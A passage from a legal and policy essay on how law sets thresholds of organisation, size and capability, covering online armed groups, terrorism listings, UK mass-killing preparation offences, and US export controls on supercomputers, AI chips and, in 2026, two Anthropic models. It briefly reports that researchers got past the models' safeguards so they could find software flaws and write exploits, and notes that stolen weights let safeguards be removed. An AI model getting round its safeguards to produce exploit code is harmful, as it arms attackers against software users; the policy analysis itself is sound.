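An advantage of the proposal is that it is based on what happens to people instead of on the weapon. But the dam is an awkward example, because isolated acts of violence do not amount to an armed conflict, however much damage they do. A more serious problem is that Baj treats the law of war mainly as a source of protection, although it also gives the state more freedom to kill and detain. A lower threshold adopted in the name of human rights could therefore leave some people with less protection than before. It would also make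 intensity easier to establish for the group of five, so more would depend on whether they count as organised.

### Groups that exist only online

Some groups have no camp or headquarters because their members have never met. In *Classification of Cyber Conflict*, Schmitt (2013) points out that one person, or a group organised entirely online, can launch a massive cyberattack, whereas traditional warfare required a state's forces or a group capable of typical military operations.

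The fullest treatment is in *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which Schmitt edited. The manual, which does not bind states, contains rules and commentary giving international experts' opinion of how existing law applies to cyber operations. The experts accept that an online group could be organised. Its leaders might, for example, divide targets among the members, share tools and check the damage to decide whether to attack again. Most of the experts think such a group can qualify even if its members never meet in person.

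Suppose a website offers malicious software and a list of targets, and thousands of visitors attack those targets independently. The experts agree that a shared goal does not make these hackers an organised armed group. Most would require a distinct group that operates as a unit, while some think an informal leadership that gives general direction could be enough.

If a party must be able to implement the law of war, online groups have a further problem. The experts saw no way for a group to do this when its members never meet in person, and they disagreed on whether that would stop it from qualifying. They may be too pessimistic, because an administrator can lock a disobedient member out of the group's accounts and tools. Limaj had roughly the same power when he threw a soldier out of his unit, and in both cases the person expelled could join another group.

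Most online groups would fail the intensity criterion first. The Tallinn experts think that cyber operations alone will rarely be intense enough, and that stealing data or even destroying it on a large scale is not enough. Germany takes a similar position, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work that collects governments' views. The Toolkit also records Costa Rica's view that a single operation that damages critical infrastructure would normally not be an armed conflict, and Austria's view that cyber activities alone could be one if they met both the intensity and organisation criteria. *Classification of cyber conflict* concludes that online groups will also find it difficult to meet the traditional organisation criterion.

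The legal position changes when a war is already under way. Hackers have joined several recent wars, and some of their groups have online channels with thousands of people. Rodenhäuser (2026), in *Civilian hackers in war*, argues that the law of war binds these hackers as individuals if their operations are sufficiently connected to the conflict. They must not attack civilian objects or target hospitals, for instance, whether or not their group is a party to the conflict. He also notes that a small group with modest skills can do significant harm if its target is badly protected.

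This partly answers the complaint that people outside an organised group have no duties under the law of war. But it applies only if a conflict already exists. If the five are the only people fighting the state, there is no conflict unless they qualify as a party themselves. In a war between two states, lawyers also disagree about the status of people in an armed group that belongs to neither side. According to the Lieber Institute's *Non-State Cyber Actors in the 12-Day War*, some regard them as civilians who can lose their protection from attack.

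### One person with the same weapons

If four of the five leave and the last member keeps all the machines, the state faces the same danger. But the remaining member cannot be a party to an armed conflict, because one person is not a collective and has nobody to command. Schmitt reaches the same conclusion about a lone hacker, however destructive the attack.

The result makes more sense if the criterion is meant to identify a body that can give orders to its members and answer for what they do, though it looks arbitrary if the criterion is meant to measure firepower. Criminal law already deals with individuals. A lone attacker who kills hundreds of people is a mass murderer, whom the police can arrest, or shoot if there is no other way to stop an imminent killing.

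A separate body of law governs when a state may use force in another country in self-defence. The Tallinn experts who think a non-state group can trigger the right of self-defence are divided on whether one person could. Even if one person could, that would not make the attacker a party to an armed conflict.

### Dropping organisation or improving the police

Lawmakers could resolve the dilemma by dropping the organisation criterion and keeping only intensity. The law of war would then cover the five and the lone attacker once the violence was intense enough. Or lawmakers could keep the criterion and give the police better means to deal with small, heavily armed groups.

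| | Intensity alone | Organisation kept, with better policing |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected attackers | The state has more freedom to kill and detain them | The police must arrest them if they can |
| People nearby | An attack may lawfully kill some of them if the expected harm is not excessive | Stricter limits on force protect them |
| Victims of the attackers | Prosecutors can charge war crimes | Prosecutors must rely on other offences, such as murder |
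| Soldiers and police officers | They can strike first and run fewer risks | They must hold back more and may run greater risks |

The argument for testing only the intensity of the violence is that victims care about its scale, not the structure of the group behind it. Heffes (2025), in *Beyond Compliance Symposium*, describes people in Haiti, Ecuador and elsewhere who suffer much as they would in a war but have little international legal protection against the groups responsible. In 2025 the ICRC counted 380 armed groups of humanitarian concern and regarded only about 130 as parties to a conflict.

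Heffes explains that many of the remaining groups are highly organised and control territory, but that the violence is not intense enough to count as armed conflict. The figures therefore don't show that organisation is the obstacle. Dropping the organisation criterion would not help the people living under these groups, and Heffes doesn't recommend it. He points instead to the ICRC and other humanitarian organisations, which already help people in situations below the threshold according to their needs.

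An intensity-only test would also be hard to apply. Common Article 3 places its duties on "each Party to the conflict", and a week of severe rioting may have no party on one side. Nobody could agree to a ceasefire on the rioters' behalf. The government could not use group membership to decide whom to target, so it might treat everyone in the crowd as a possible enemy. The ICRC's *The risks and legal limits of involving self-defence groups* (2025) explains that identifying a party also helps the organisation work out whom to speak to when fighters misbehave.

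Better policing avoids these problems, and governments already have much of the legal authority they need. Writing about hackers in *Beyond state-centrism*, Schmitt and Watts (2016) explain that a state has full jurisdiction over people on its own territory and can also outlaw some acts that foreigners commit abroad against its citizens or its security.

Autonomous weapons even make police law easier for the state to follow in one respect. Its strict limits on lethal force protect people, not machines, so the police or the army can shoot down the group's drones without first establishing that there is a war, as long as they take care not to hurt anyone below. The state needs the law of war mainly if it wants to kill the five members themselves when they pose no immediate threat. If it can find them, it can often arrest them, which is far easier with five people than with an army.

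This works much less well if the five are in another country. Schmitt and Watts note that a state needs the other government's consent to enforce its law there. If that government refuses or does not control the area, police can stop some of the machines through better policing at home, but they cannot reach the people who send them.

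## Designating a terrorist or criminal organisation

A government that cannot arrest attackers in another country can still put their group on a terrorism list, whether or not there is an armed conflict. Listing makes it harder for the group to raise money, travel or find help. The legal definitions behind these lists require very little organisation, and some would cover a group of two.

### The three findings for an American listing

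Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State may designate a group as a foreign terrorist organisation only after finding that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorism or retains the "capability and intent" to do so, and that its terrorism threatens American nationals or national security. Officials first compile a record, which may include classified information. The Secretary notifies congressional leaders seven days before publishing the designation in the Federal Register. The group then has 30 days to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington.

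The US statute on designating terrorist organisations mentions capability, which few laws with size thresholds do. Capability matters only if the Secretary cannot show that the group already engages in terrorism, and the Secretary must then also find intent. Congress added the reference to capability and intent in 2001, according to the notes to the statute on CounselStack, a legal database. The statute doesn't specify how much capability is enough or how to measure it.

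The courts have added little, as the case of the People's Mojahedin of Iran, an exiled opposition group, shows. The group said it had renounced violence in 2001 and given up its weapons in Iraq in 2003, but the State Department kept it on the list. In 2010 the appeals court told the department to reconsider, because the group had not had a proper chance to answer the unclassified evidence. The judges did not decide whether the group was still capable of terrorism. The department removed it from the list in 2012.

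The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, objects that judges defer heavily to the Secretary and may rely on information the group cannot see, and that the group must wait two years before asking for an administrative review. Judges have also refused to review the third finding because they regard threats to national security as a matter for the executive.

### How small a group can be

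American immigration law has a much looser definition. USCIS, the US immigration agency, describes three tiers of terrorist organisation. The first two cover groups the government has formally listed. Tier III covers any "group of two or more individuals, whether organized or not", that engages in terrorist activity or has a subgroup that does.

Officials don't have to list a Tier III group in advance. They decide case by case when they consider someone's application. According to NIPNLG's *Undesignated (Tier III) Terrorist Organization Tracker* (2023), immigration advocates complain that people have suffered for their links to groups allied with the United States. Domitz (2023) quotes a former member of the immigration appeals board who pointed out that the wording, read literally, covers several people who fire a gun in an abandoned house and cause substantial damage.

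Executive Order 13224, which President George W. Bush signed in September 2001, lets the US government freeze the property of foreign individuals and organisations that have committed terrorism or pose a significant risk of committing it. A person can therefore be listed without belonging to a group. Americans may not do business with anyone on the list.

A 2017 European Union directive defines a terrorist group as a "structured group of more than two persons" that exists for a period of time and acts in concert to commit terrorist offences. A group counts as structured if it did not form randomly for the immediate commission of an offence, even if it has no formal roles, continuous membership or developed structure.

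The UN convention against organised crime, adopted in 2000, defines "structured" in the same way as EU terrorism law and also requires at least three people. The main difference is the motive. An organised criminal group must seek a financial or other material benefit, while a terrorist group in EU law must aim to intimidate a population, coerce a government or destabilise a country.

In *Boyle v. United States* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered how much structure a criminal group needs. Boyle belonged to a loose crew that stole from banks' night-deposit boxes in several states. The crew had a core of regular members but no leader and no long-term plan. Prosecutors charged him under a racketeering law that was written with the Mafia in mind and applies to people who commit crimes through an "enterprise".

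Seven of the nine justices upheld his conviction. They held that an informal enterprise needs a purpose, relationships among the people involved, and enough time to pursue the purpose, but not a hierarchy, a name, regular meetings or rules. The two dissenters thought Congress had meant something more like a business. They argued that on the majority's reading, proof that several people committed a series of crimes together would usually prove the enterprise too. Radin and Coats have much the same worry about armed groups.

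| Law | Fewest people | Structure required |
|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Terrorist Organization list | Not stated, though "organization" implies at least two | No particular structure |
| US immigration law, Tier III | Two | None |
| US Executive Order 13224 | One | None for an individual |
| EU directive on terrorism | Three | Some duration and joint action, but no formal roles |
| UK Terrorism Act 2000 | Not stated, though "association or combination of persons" implies two | None |
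| UN organised crime convention | Three | Some duration and joint action, but no formal roles |
| US racketeering law after *Boyle* | Two in practice | Purpose, relationships and enough time, but no hierarchy |

Five people with autonomous weapons would meet every numerical threshold in the table. They could easily qualify as a terrorist group, though it is uncertain whether they would count as a party to an armed conflict.

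### Where size still matters

Most tiny groups never appear on a list, because officials have to choose which ones justify the effort. British law makes this choice explicit. The Home Secretary must first believe that an organisation of any size is "concerned in terrorism", which includes promoting or encouraging it. She then decides whether to ask Parliament to approve a ban. Size matters at this stage, because under Home Office policy she considers the nature and scale of the group's activities, the threat it poses, and the extent of its presence in the UK.

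The dispute over banning Palestine Action was partly about scale. The British protest group breaks into arms factories and military sites, and the ban came about because members raided the Brize Norton air base in June 2025. The UK's definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property for a political cause, so a group can be banned without having killed anyone. But a lower court quashed the ban, partly because only a small number of the group's actions amounted to terrorism.

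In June 2026 the Court of Appeal restored the ban on Palestine Action. Landmark Chambers' *Court of Appeal finds proscription of Palestine Action lawful* reports that the judges found the Home Secretary had followed her policy and struck a fair balance between free expression and the interests of the community. The decision is likely to influence how courts treat similar challenges for years, according to Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal overturns Palestine Action proscription ruling*. A group arguing that it is too small or too rarely violent to ban will have to overcome considerable judicial deference.

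Size also affects which suspects the police watch. Jonathan Hall was the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation when he wrote *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (2025). He repeats an earlier reviewer's example of a lone, violent eccentric who campaigns against the use of electricity. That person might meet the legal definition of a terrorist, but Hall thinks it can make sense to leave the case to the local police. Counter-terrorism officers already have more than 800 live investigations involving thousands of people, and investigating every violent eccentric would take them away from other work.

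Listing a group with many members and admirers can also expose more people to prosecution, because British law makes it a crime to belong to a banned group, invite support for it or display its symbols. Against a cell of five with no followers, a listing adds little to the charges the police could already bring for planning an attack.

### Online networks and drug cartels

Terrorgram was a network of channels on the messaging app Telegram where neo-Nazis shared instructions for attacks and praised mass killers. The UK banned it in April 2024. In January 2025 the US sanctioned what it called the Terrorgram Collective and three of its leaders, who lived in Brazil, Croatia and South Africa, under Executive Order 13224.

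The Tallinn Manual would not treat strangers who use the same website to find targets as an organised armed group. Terrorism law is less demanding, and a ban on encouraging terrorism suits a network that mainly does that. It is less clear who belongs to such a network, because subscribing to a channel is weak evidence of membership. The same people can also open another channel under a new name. By naming the leaders as well, the US could keep its sanctions on them whatever happened to the group.

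Even when membership is uncertain, the network can be useful evidence. Hall points out that an attacker who seeks fame among a particular forum's users may share their objectives. This can help prosecutors show that the attacker was advancing a cause, which the British definition of terrorism requires.

The drug cartels that the US designated in February 2025 were easily large enough to meet a size test. President Trump's order the month before, quoted in Costs of War's *Terrorizing Migrants*, described international cartels as a threat "beyond that posed by traditional organized crime" and compared them to insurgents. The State Department then designated eight groups, six of them Mexican cartels.

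The harder question was whether the cartels engage in terrorism or only in crime. The American definition of terrorist activity excludes the use of guns and bombs "for mere personal monetary gain", an exception that covers much of what a cartel does. But the definition also includes assassination and hostage-taking, without that exception, so a cartel that murders officials can qualify even if its ultimate aim is profit.

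Designating an organisation this large affects many people who do not want to help it. A shopkeeper who pays protection money to a cartel is giving it support, and may therefore be barred from asylum in the US. Immigration judges recognise no general exception for people who paid under threat, although the government can grant exemptions.

In November 2025 the US also designated the Cartel de los Soles. Venezuelans had long used the name loosely for military officers involved in the drug trade. American prosecutors had earlier described it as an organisation that Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, helped to lead, but in their revised indictment of January 2026 they called it a patronage system. If that is right, the first of the three findings is doubtful, because corruption may be widespread among a country's officers without making them an organisation.

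### The lone attacker without a cause

In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls in Southport, in the north of England. The judge accepted that the attack was not legally terrorism, because there was no evidence that Rudakubana wanted to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. This made no difference to the murder charges, but Hall found that the case exposed a gap in the law on people who are still planning an attack.

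British law lets the police step in early against a planned killing if two people are planning it or if it is for a cause. Two people who agree to commit murder are guilty of conspiracy, even if they never attempt it. Someone who prepares an attack for a cause commits a terrorism offence even when acting alone, and a written plan can be enough. A lone planner without a cause commits neither offence. The law on attempts is little help to the police here, because it requires more than preparation.

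Cases in Hall's review show how the law treats people who plot together differently from someone who plans alone. Two teenagers in Northallerton, Yorkshire, were 14 when they planned to shoot pupils and teachers at their school, and a court convicted them of plotting together. Kyle Davies, a 19-year-old who idolised the killers in the 1999 Columbine school shooting, had no partner, but the police had a case because he ordered a pistol and ammunition online. Hall says they could not have prosecuted him for making careful handwritten plans for a massacre if they had found nothing else.

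Conspiracy therefore works as a size threshold of two people. It once made more sense as a proxy for capability than it does now. Hall notes that bomb-making used to require documents that terrorist groups circulated in secret, or lessons from other terrorists, but instructions are now widely available online. In 2021 Emad Al Swealmeen built a bomb alone in a rented flat and set it off outside a hospital in Liverpool. Hall thinks gun control is still the UK's main protection against school shootings, and that reliable 3D-printed guns would be "a game-changer" if they became easy to get.

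That review does not cover AI. Hall had written about AI in the *Telegraph* in January 2024, after trying a chatbot that posed as an Islamic State leader. He argued that only humans can commit terrorism offences, so it can be hard to find anyone legally responsible when a chatbot's output encourages terrorism. Conspiracy raises a similar problem because it requires an agreement with another person, so someone who plans a killing with a chatbot instead of a friend still counts as acting alone.

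Hall recommends that the government consider a new offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, for anyone who takes any step to prepare to kill two or more people. The offence would depend on the number of intended victims rather than attackers, and the prosecution would not have to prove that the attack was meant to advance a cause. The government had already proposed a separate offence of possessing a weapon with violent intent, but Hall thought its four-year maximum was too low for someone who plans to kill.

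The BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier* reported in July 2025 that the home secretary, Yvette Cooper, had promised an offence of preparing mass killings. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) included it in plans for a National Security Bill. The document also reports that Prevent, the British programme to steer people away from terrorism, received 469 referrals in the year to March 2025 about a fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks where no other ideology was listed. Of these, 279 came in the last three months, up from 82 in the previous quarter. Some of the increase may be because teachers and others became more alert after Rudakubana was sentenced in January 2025.

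### Who else a wider law would catch

Hall strongly advised the government against widening the definition of terrorism to close the gap. Police powers to hold suspects for up to 14 days without charge and to stop travellers without suspicion depend on that definition, as do offences of encouraging terrorism. If extreme violence counted as terrorism whatever its purpose, people who swapped violent footage of a war could risk prosecution. Extortion rackets and football hooliganism might also count as terrorism. The government accepted this advice, according to a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).

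The ban on Palestine Action shows how broadly an existing definition can apply. JURIST's *UK dispatch* (2026) counts 1,630 arrests of peaceful protesters and objects that the police can now arrest someone merely for holding a placard. More than 700 people face charges with a maximum sentence of six months, according to AEJ UK's *Appeal court rules ban on Palestine Action is lawful* (2026). The same article reports that four members received longer sentences than usual for a raid on an arms factory that caused over £1 million of damage, because the judge found a terrorist connection. Since courts could already punish the people who did the damage, the ban mostly added a way to punish their supporters.

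Since July 2026 British ministers have also been able to designate bodies linked to foreign states. According to explanatory notes published by UK Parliament (2026), they can do so if they believe a body has been involved in threats from a foreign power and consider designation necessary to protect the UK. This test suits cases where a hostile state hires a few local criminals, because the link to the state matters more than the size of the group.

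Expressing support for a designated body is now a crime (Defence Online, 2026). Index on Censorship sees some merit in the law but complains in *The UK government rushing through terror laws will stifle journalism* (2026) that Parliament had only a few weeks to consider such broad powers. The government replies in its *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026 overarching factsheet* that it drafted the law to be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, including the right to free expression. Courts can enforce that right, which offers some protection, but the Palestine Action case suggests that they will give ministers the benefit of the doubt.

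The case for early intervention is stronger when the law targets an individual who intends to kill than when it lists a group. A listing starts with a minister's belief about the group and can criminalise people who have never planned any violence. Hall's proposed offence would require prosecutors to prove to a jury that the defendant intended to kill at least two people.

Juries might mistake a fantasy for a plan. Hall accepts that offences of this kind depend on police, prosecutors and juries not "making terrible mistakes" about someone's intentions, and that very few of the young people who boast online about violence ever act. Parliament could reduce the risk by requiring a practical step, such as buying materials or visiting the target, before writing in a notebook becomes a crime. The police would then have to wait longer to make an arrest, and might have very little time left to prevent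 an attack.

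## Licensing exports by buyer and by computing power

A government can control who buys the equipment needed for an attack long before anyone plans one. If the buyers are abroad and beyond its reach, it can still punish a domestic seller who supplies them without a licence.

### Four questions about a sale

A licensing officer asks what the item is, where it is going, who the end user is and what the item is for. An exporter usually starts with the first two. BIS, the American export control agency, lists controlled items with technical limits for each, and each entry shows which destinations need a licence. The end user or the purpose can add a licence requirement, so even an ordinary computer may need a licence if the seller knows that the buyer will use it to design missiles.

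Officers often need to know about size to answer these questions, though none of them is directly about it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains how officers review certain less powerful chips bound for China. They check whether the buyer has ties to a military or intelligence service, whether the chips will go into a cluster (many chips linked to work on the same task), how large the data centre is, and whether outside customers will use it. The buyer's headcount doesn't matter, because ten people could train a powerful model with an enormous cluster, and even ten thousand staff couldn't make up for not having one.

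### Named buyers and their owners

GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), an audit for the US Congress, describes BIS's Entity List as covering foreign buyers likely to divert goods to missiles or weapons of mass destruction. BIS now also lists parties for other national security and foreign policy reasons. A listed party can be any size, including a single person.

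A list is useful only if somebody checks the actual buyer against it. In the mid-1990s the US left exporters to decide whether a foreign customer for a powerful computer was military. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that in 1997 several such computers went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military buyer in China. Congress then made exporters notify the Commerce Department before such sales to countries of concern. If any reviewing agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

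A listed company can also easily change its name or buy through a subsidiary that appears on no list. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies in which listed parties own at least 50%, but that November it suspended the extension for a year under a trade truce with China. An exporter has to check whether the suspension still applies.

Controls on AI chips use a broader ownership test. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell the most advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is. An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell these chips to a four-person sales office in Malaysia if the office's parent company is in Shenzhen.

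Some Chinese companies may have got around this test after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing a different set of chip rules. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia bought top Nvidia chips without licences. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters that the parent-company requirement was older than the rules it had stopped enforcing and still applied.

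The ownership test catches a small subsidiary of a large company, but not an independent firm that secretly buys for someone else. To find such buyers, officers have to ask why a firm with no obvious customers wants so many chips.

### Supercomputers and the rising line

In the 1990s the US controlled computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO's *Export Controls* explained in 1998 that a higher figure in principle meant more raw power, but did not measure how well a machine would run a particular program.

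From January 1996 the US sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan, in the first tier, needed no licence. Exports to Iran, Iraq and Libya, in the fourth, were essentially banned. China, Russia, India and Israel were among the 50 countries in the third tier, where the licensing threshold at first depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military.

| Date | Speed above which third-tier countries needed a licence |
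|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The civilian threshold rose 27-fold in six years, mainly because ordinary computers kept getting faster. In August 2000 the government expected eight-processor machines running at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. It saw no point in controlling computers that anyone could buy, so it set the threshold just above them, at 28,000 MTOPS. Export lawyers use the term "foreign availability" for this problem, in which a control does not achieve its purpose because a country can get enough comparable goods elsewhere.

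That explains why a government would raise the limit, but it doesn't establish whether the faster computers were safe to sell. The law required the President to report on all potential military uses of computers up to the new limit. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known uses and didn't assess how any of them would affect American security. The Pentagon had taken its information from a 1998 study whose authors admitted they could not tell which countries were able to put such computers to military use.

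The auditors' main objection was that the rule controlled one machine at a time. An advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters from readily available parts with speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed this in February 2000. In August 2000, the threshold for a single machine was still 28,000 MTOPS. An Indian facility on the Entity List was advertising its own clusters.

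Clusters were harder to run than to build, because without commercial software, somebody had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines by hand. So a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was not always as useful as a single machine with the same rating. But the skills to build a cluster were available worldwide, and a determined weapons laboratory could presumably find people to run one.

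MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended almost entirely on the processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the Bush administration defended the January 2002 increase by arguing that countries could link small computers into clusters that rival a supercomputer, and the auditors again found the increase poorly justified. The administration had a point, since a threshold that any buyer can get around mostly hurts honest sellers. But that was a reason to find a better control, and raising the threshold did not provide one.

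In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts calculations on 64-bit numbers and weights them by type of processor. This is a better measure of a scientific computer, but it does not stop buyers from linking machines that fall below the licensing threshold. GAO had said in 2000 that none of the three alternatives then under study would solve that problem.

### Chip limits and the diffusion rule

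BIS measures AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, widely used to train AI models, can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

The strictest controls cover chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area) of at least 5.92. The density test is meant to catch small chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one.

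BIS began restricting sales of such chips to China in October 2022. It set no minimum quantity because it reasoned that Chinese military and intelligence services could make dangerous use of even a few. For most other countries, it worried that somebody might build a cluster large enough to train a leading model. The Biden administration therefore added limits on quantity in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, commonly called the diffusion rule, which it published in January 2025.

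The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they promised to follow certain conditions. The strict rules for China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed as they were. Buyers everywhere else had three options:

- **A small order.** Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.
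- **A licence under the country cap.** BIS would normally approve larger orders until a country's licensed chips reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027.
- **Validated status.** A company that passed a security review could have a separate allowance in each country, rising from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 5 billion in 2027.

BIS set the allowance for validated companies about a year behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. It meant the size limits to delay competitors at the frontier, and they allowed nearly everyone else to use AI.

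The rule also required a licence to export the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that some AI safety laws also use. Weights are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and anyone who has them can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

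Models whose developers had published the weights were exempt, because BIS judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks for the time being. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, since there would be little reason to steal them. As open models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed models, even if the dangers of those models stayed the same.

SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, complained that the rule put country quotas on a vast range of mainstream products, regardless of the buyer's purpose or how small the cluster was. The exemption for small orders addresses part of this complaint, but a hospital network that wanted 2,000 chips for medical research would still have drawn on the same national quota as a company trying to train a frontier model.

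### A small order and a large one

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule in late 2025, and two unrelated companies in Brazil, a country in the middle group, had ordered H100s from an American seller.

| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Total TPP | 15.8 million | 316 million |
| Within the annual exemption of 26.9 million? | Yes | No |
| Share of Brazil's cap of 790 million | None | 40% |
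| Procedure | No licence, but the buyer certifies that it is within the limit and the seller informs BIS | A licence, which BIS would normally grant while there was room under the cap |

If BIS had already licensed 600 million TPP for Brazil, the large order would take the total to 916 million, and BIS would refuse it. The buyer could apply for validated status, which would allow it about 1.58 billion TPP at the end of 2025. Or Brazil's government could promise to protect the chips, and the US might then double the country's cap.

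The rule had a weakness similar to the one auditors had found in the supercomputer controls. Twelve companies could each have bought 1,700 chips under the exemption, more than 20,000 in total, and none of the chips would have counted towards the cap. The exemption did not let the companies pass the chips on to one another, but they might still have rented the computing power to the same customer, because BIS had long held that using a computer remotely is not an export.

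The exemption kept small buyers well away from frontier training. At 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for training, 1,700 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year and would need almost five years to reach 10²⁶. A cluster that used all of Brazil's cap could reach that total in about two months. However, 1,700 chips are far more than a small group needs to run a model that somebody else has trained.

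### What is in force now

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, but did not formally remove it until 19 November 2026. The removal ended the country caps, the small-order exemption and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of an older rule, which also lets it control foreign-made chips produced with American technology.

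The rule that removed it, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Older licence requirements still apply to countries that raise national security or missile concerns, or that are under an arms embargo. American companies can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale.

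The same rule covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to give Chinese companies, or companies from other arms-embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster across linked buildings.

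A data centre can also cross the threshold after the chips arrive, by taking on Chinese customers, and it then needs a licence of its own. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

The US has loosened its rules on some direct sales to China while tightening those on renting. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, as long as their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory speed is also under a limit (BIS, 2026). If the seller meets certain conditions, BIS now decides case by case. Under the rule in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the volume sold for use in the US, and the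 buyer must screen remote users.

| Transaction in December 2026 | Position |
|---|---|
| An H200 for a company in China | Licence required, case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions |
| The same chip for a Chinese company's subsidiary in France | Licence required |
| The chip for a Malaysian company | Licence required |
| The chip for an American company's data centre in Malaysia | Usually no licence, but the exporter must report it |
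| The chip for a French data centre that rents 20 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence required |
| The chip for a French data centre with no such customers | Usually no licence |

The limit of 21,000 is more than four times the TPP at which the strictest controls begin. Sellers still need a licence, so the change loosens controls less than the old increases in the supercomputer threshold did. But it follows the same pattern, in which chips that were considered too dangerous to sell become acceptable a few years later as better ones appear.

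### The withdrawal of two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two finished AI models. It ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everybody.

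The government was apparently concerned about what the models could do. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that researchers had found a way past the safeguards, which could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The licence requirement was the same for a foreign student and a foreign army, and did not depend on how many staff or chips a buyer had.

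Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that this capability was special. The company wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so. If its account was right, the order was under-inclusive because it left similar models on the market. The order was certainly over-inclusive, since it cut off hundreds of millions of people to stop a few potential attackers.

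The government did not publish the order, so outsiders could not check its reasoning. It used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that a particular export needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* (2026), the government had often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, but never one this broad. The letter set no test score or other technical limit that Anthropic could meet or that another company could use to predict whether its model would face a similar order.

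The order's legal basis was also doubtful. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The November rule on data centres has a stronger legal basis because it controls where the chips go and how their owners use them, instead of treating each customer's login as an export.

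On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government was again basing access on who the user was, which favoured established institutions, such as operators of critical infrastructure, over small firms that might have been just as trustworthy.

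The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear why officials had changed their minds. Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical parameters, so that every developer would know which capabilities concern it. Unlike the June order, such a control would set a threshold based on capability itself.

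### Ways around a limit on chips

Critics of chip controls argue that a country or group can get advanced AI without buying many chips. It can download published weights, steal unpublished ones, rent computing power abroad, or copy a better model through distillation. BIS itself warned in the diffusion rule that a terrorist organisation with stolen weights could use the model permanently, and that it would be hard to stop copies from spreading after a single leak.

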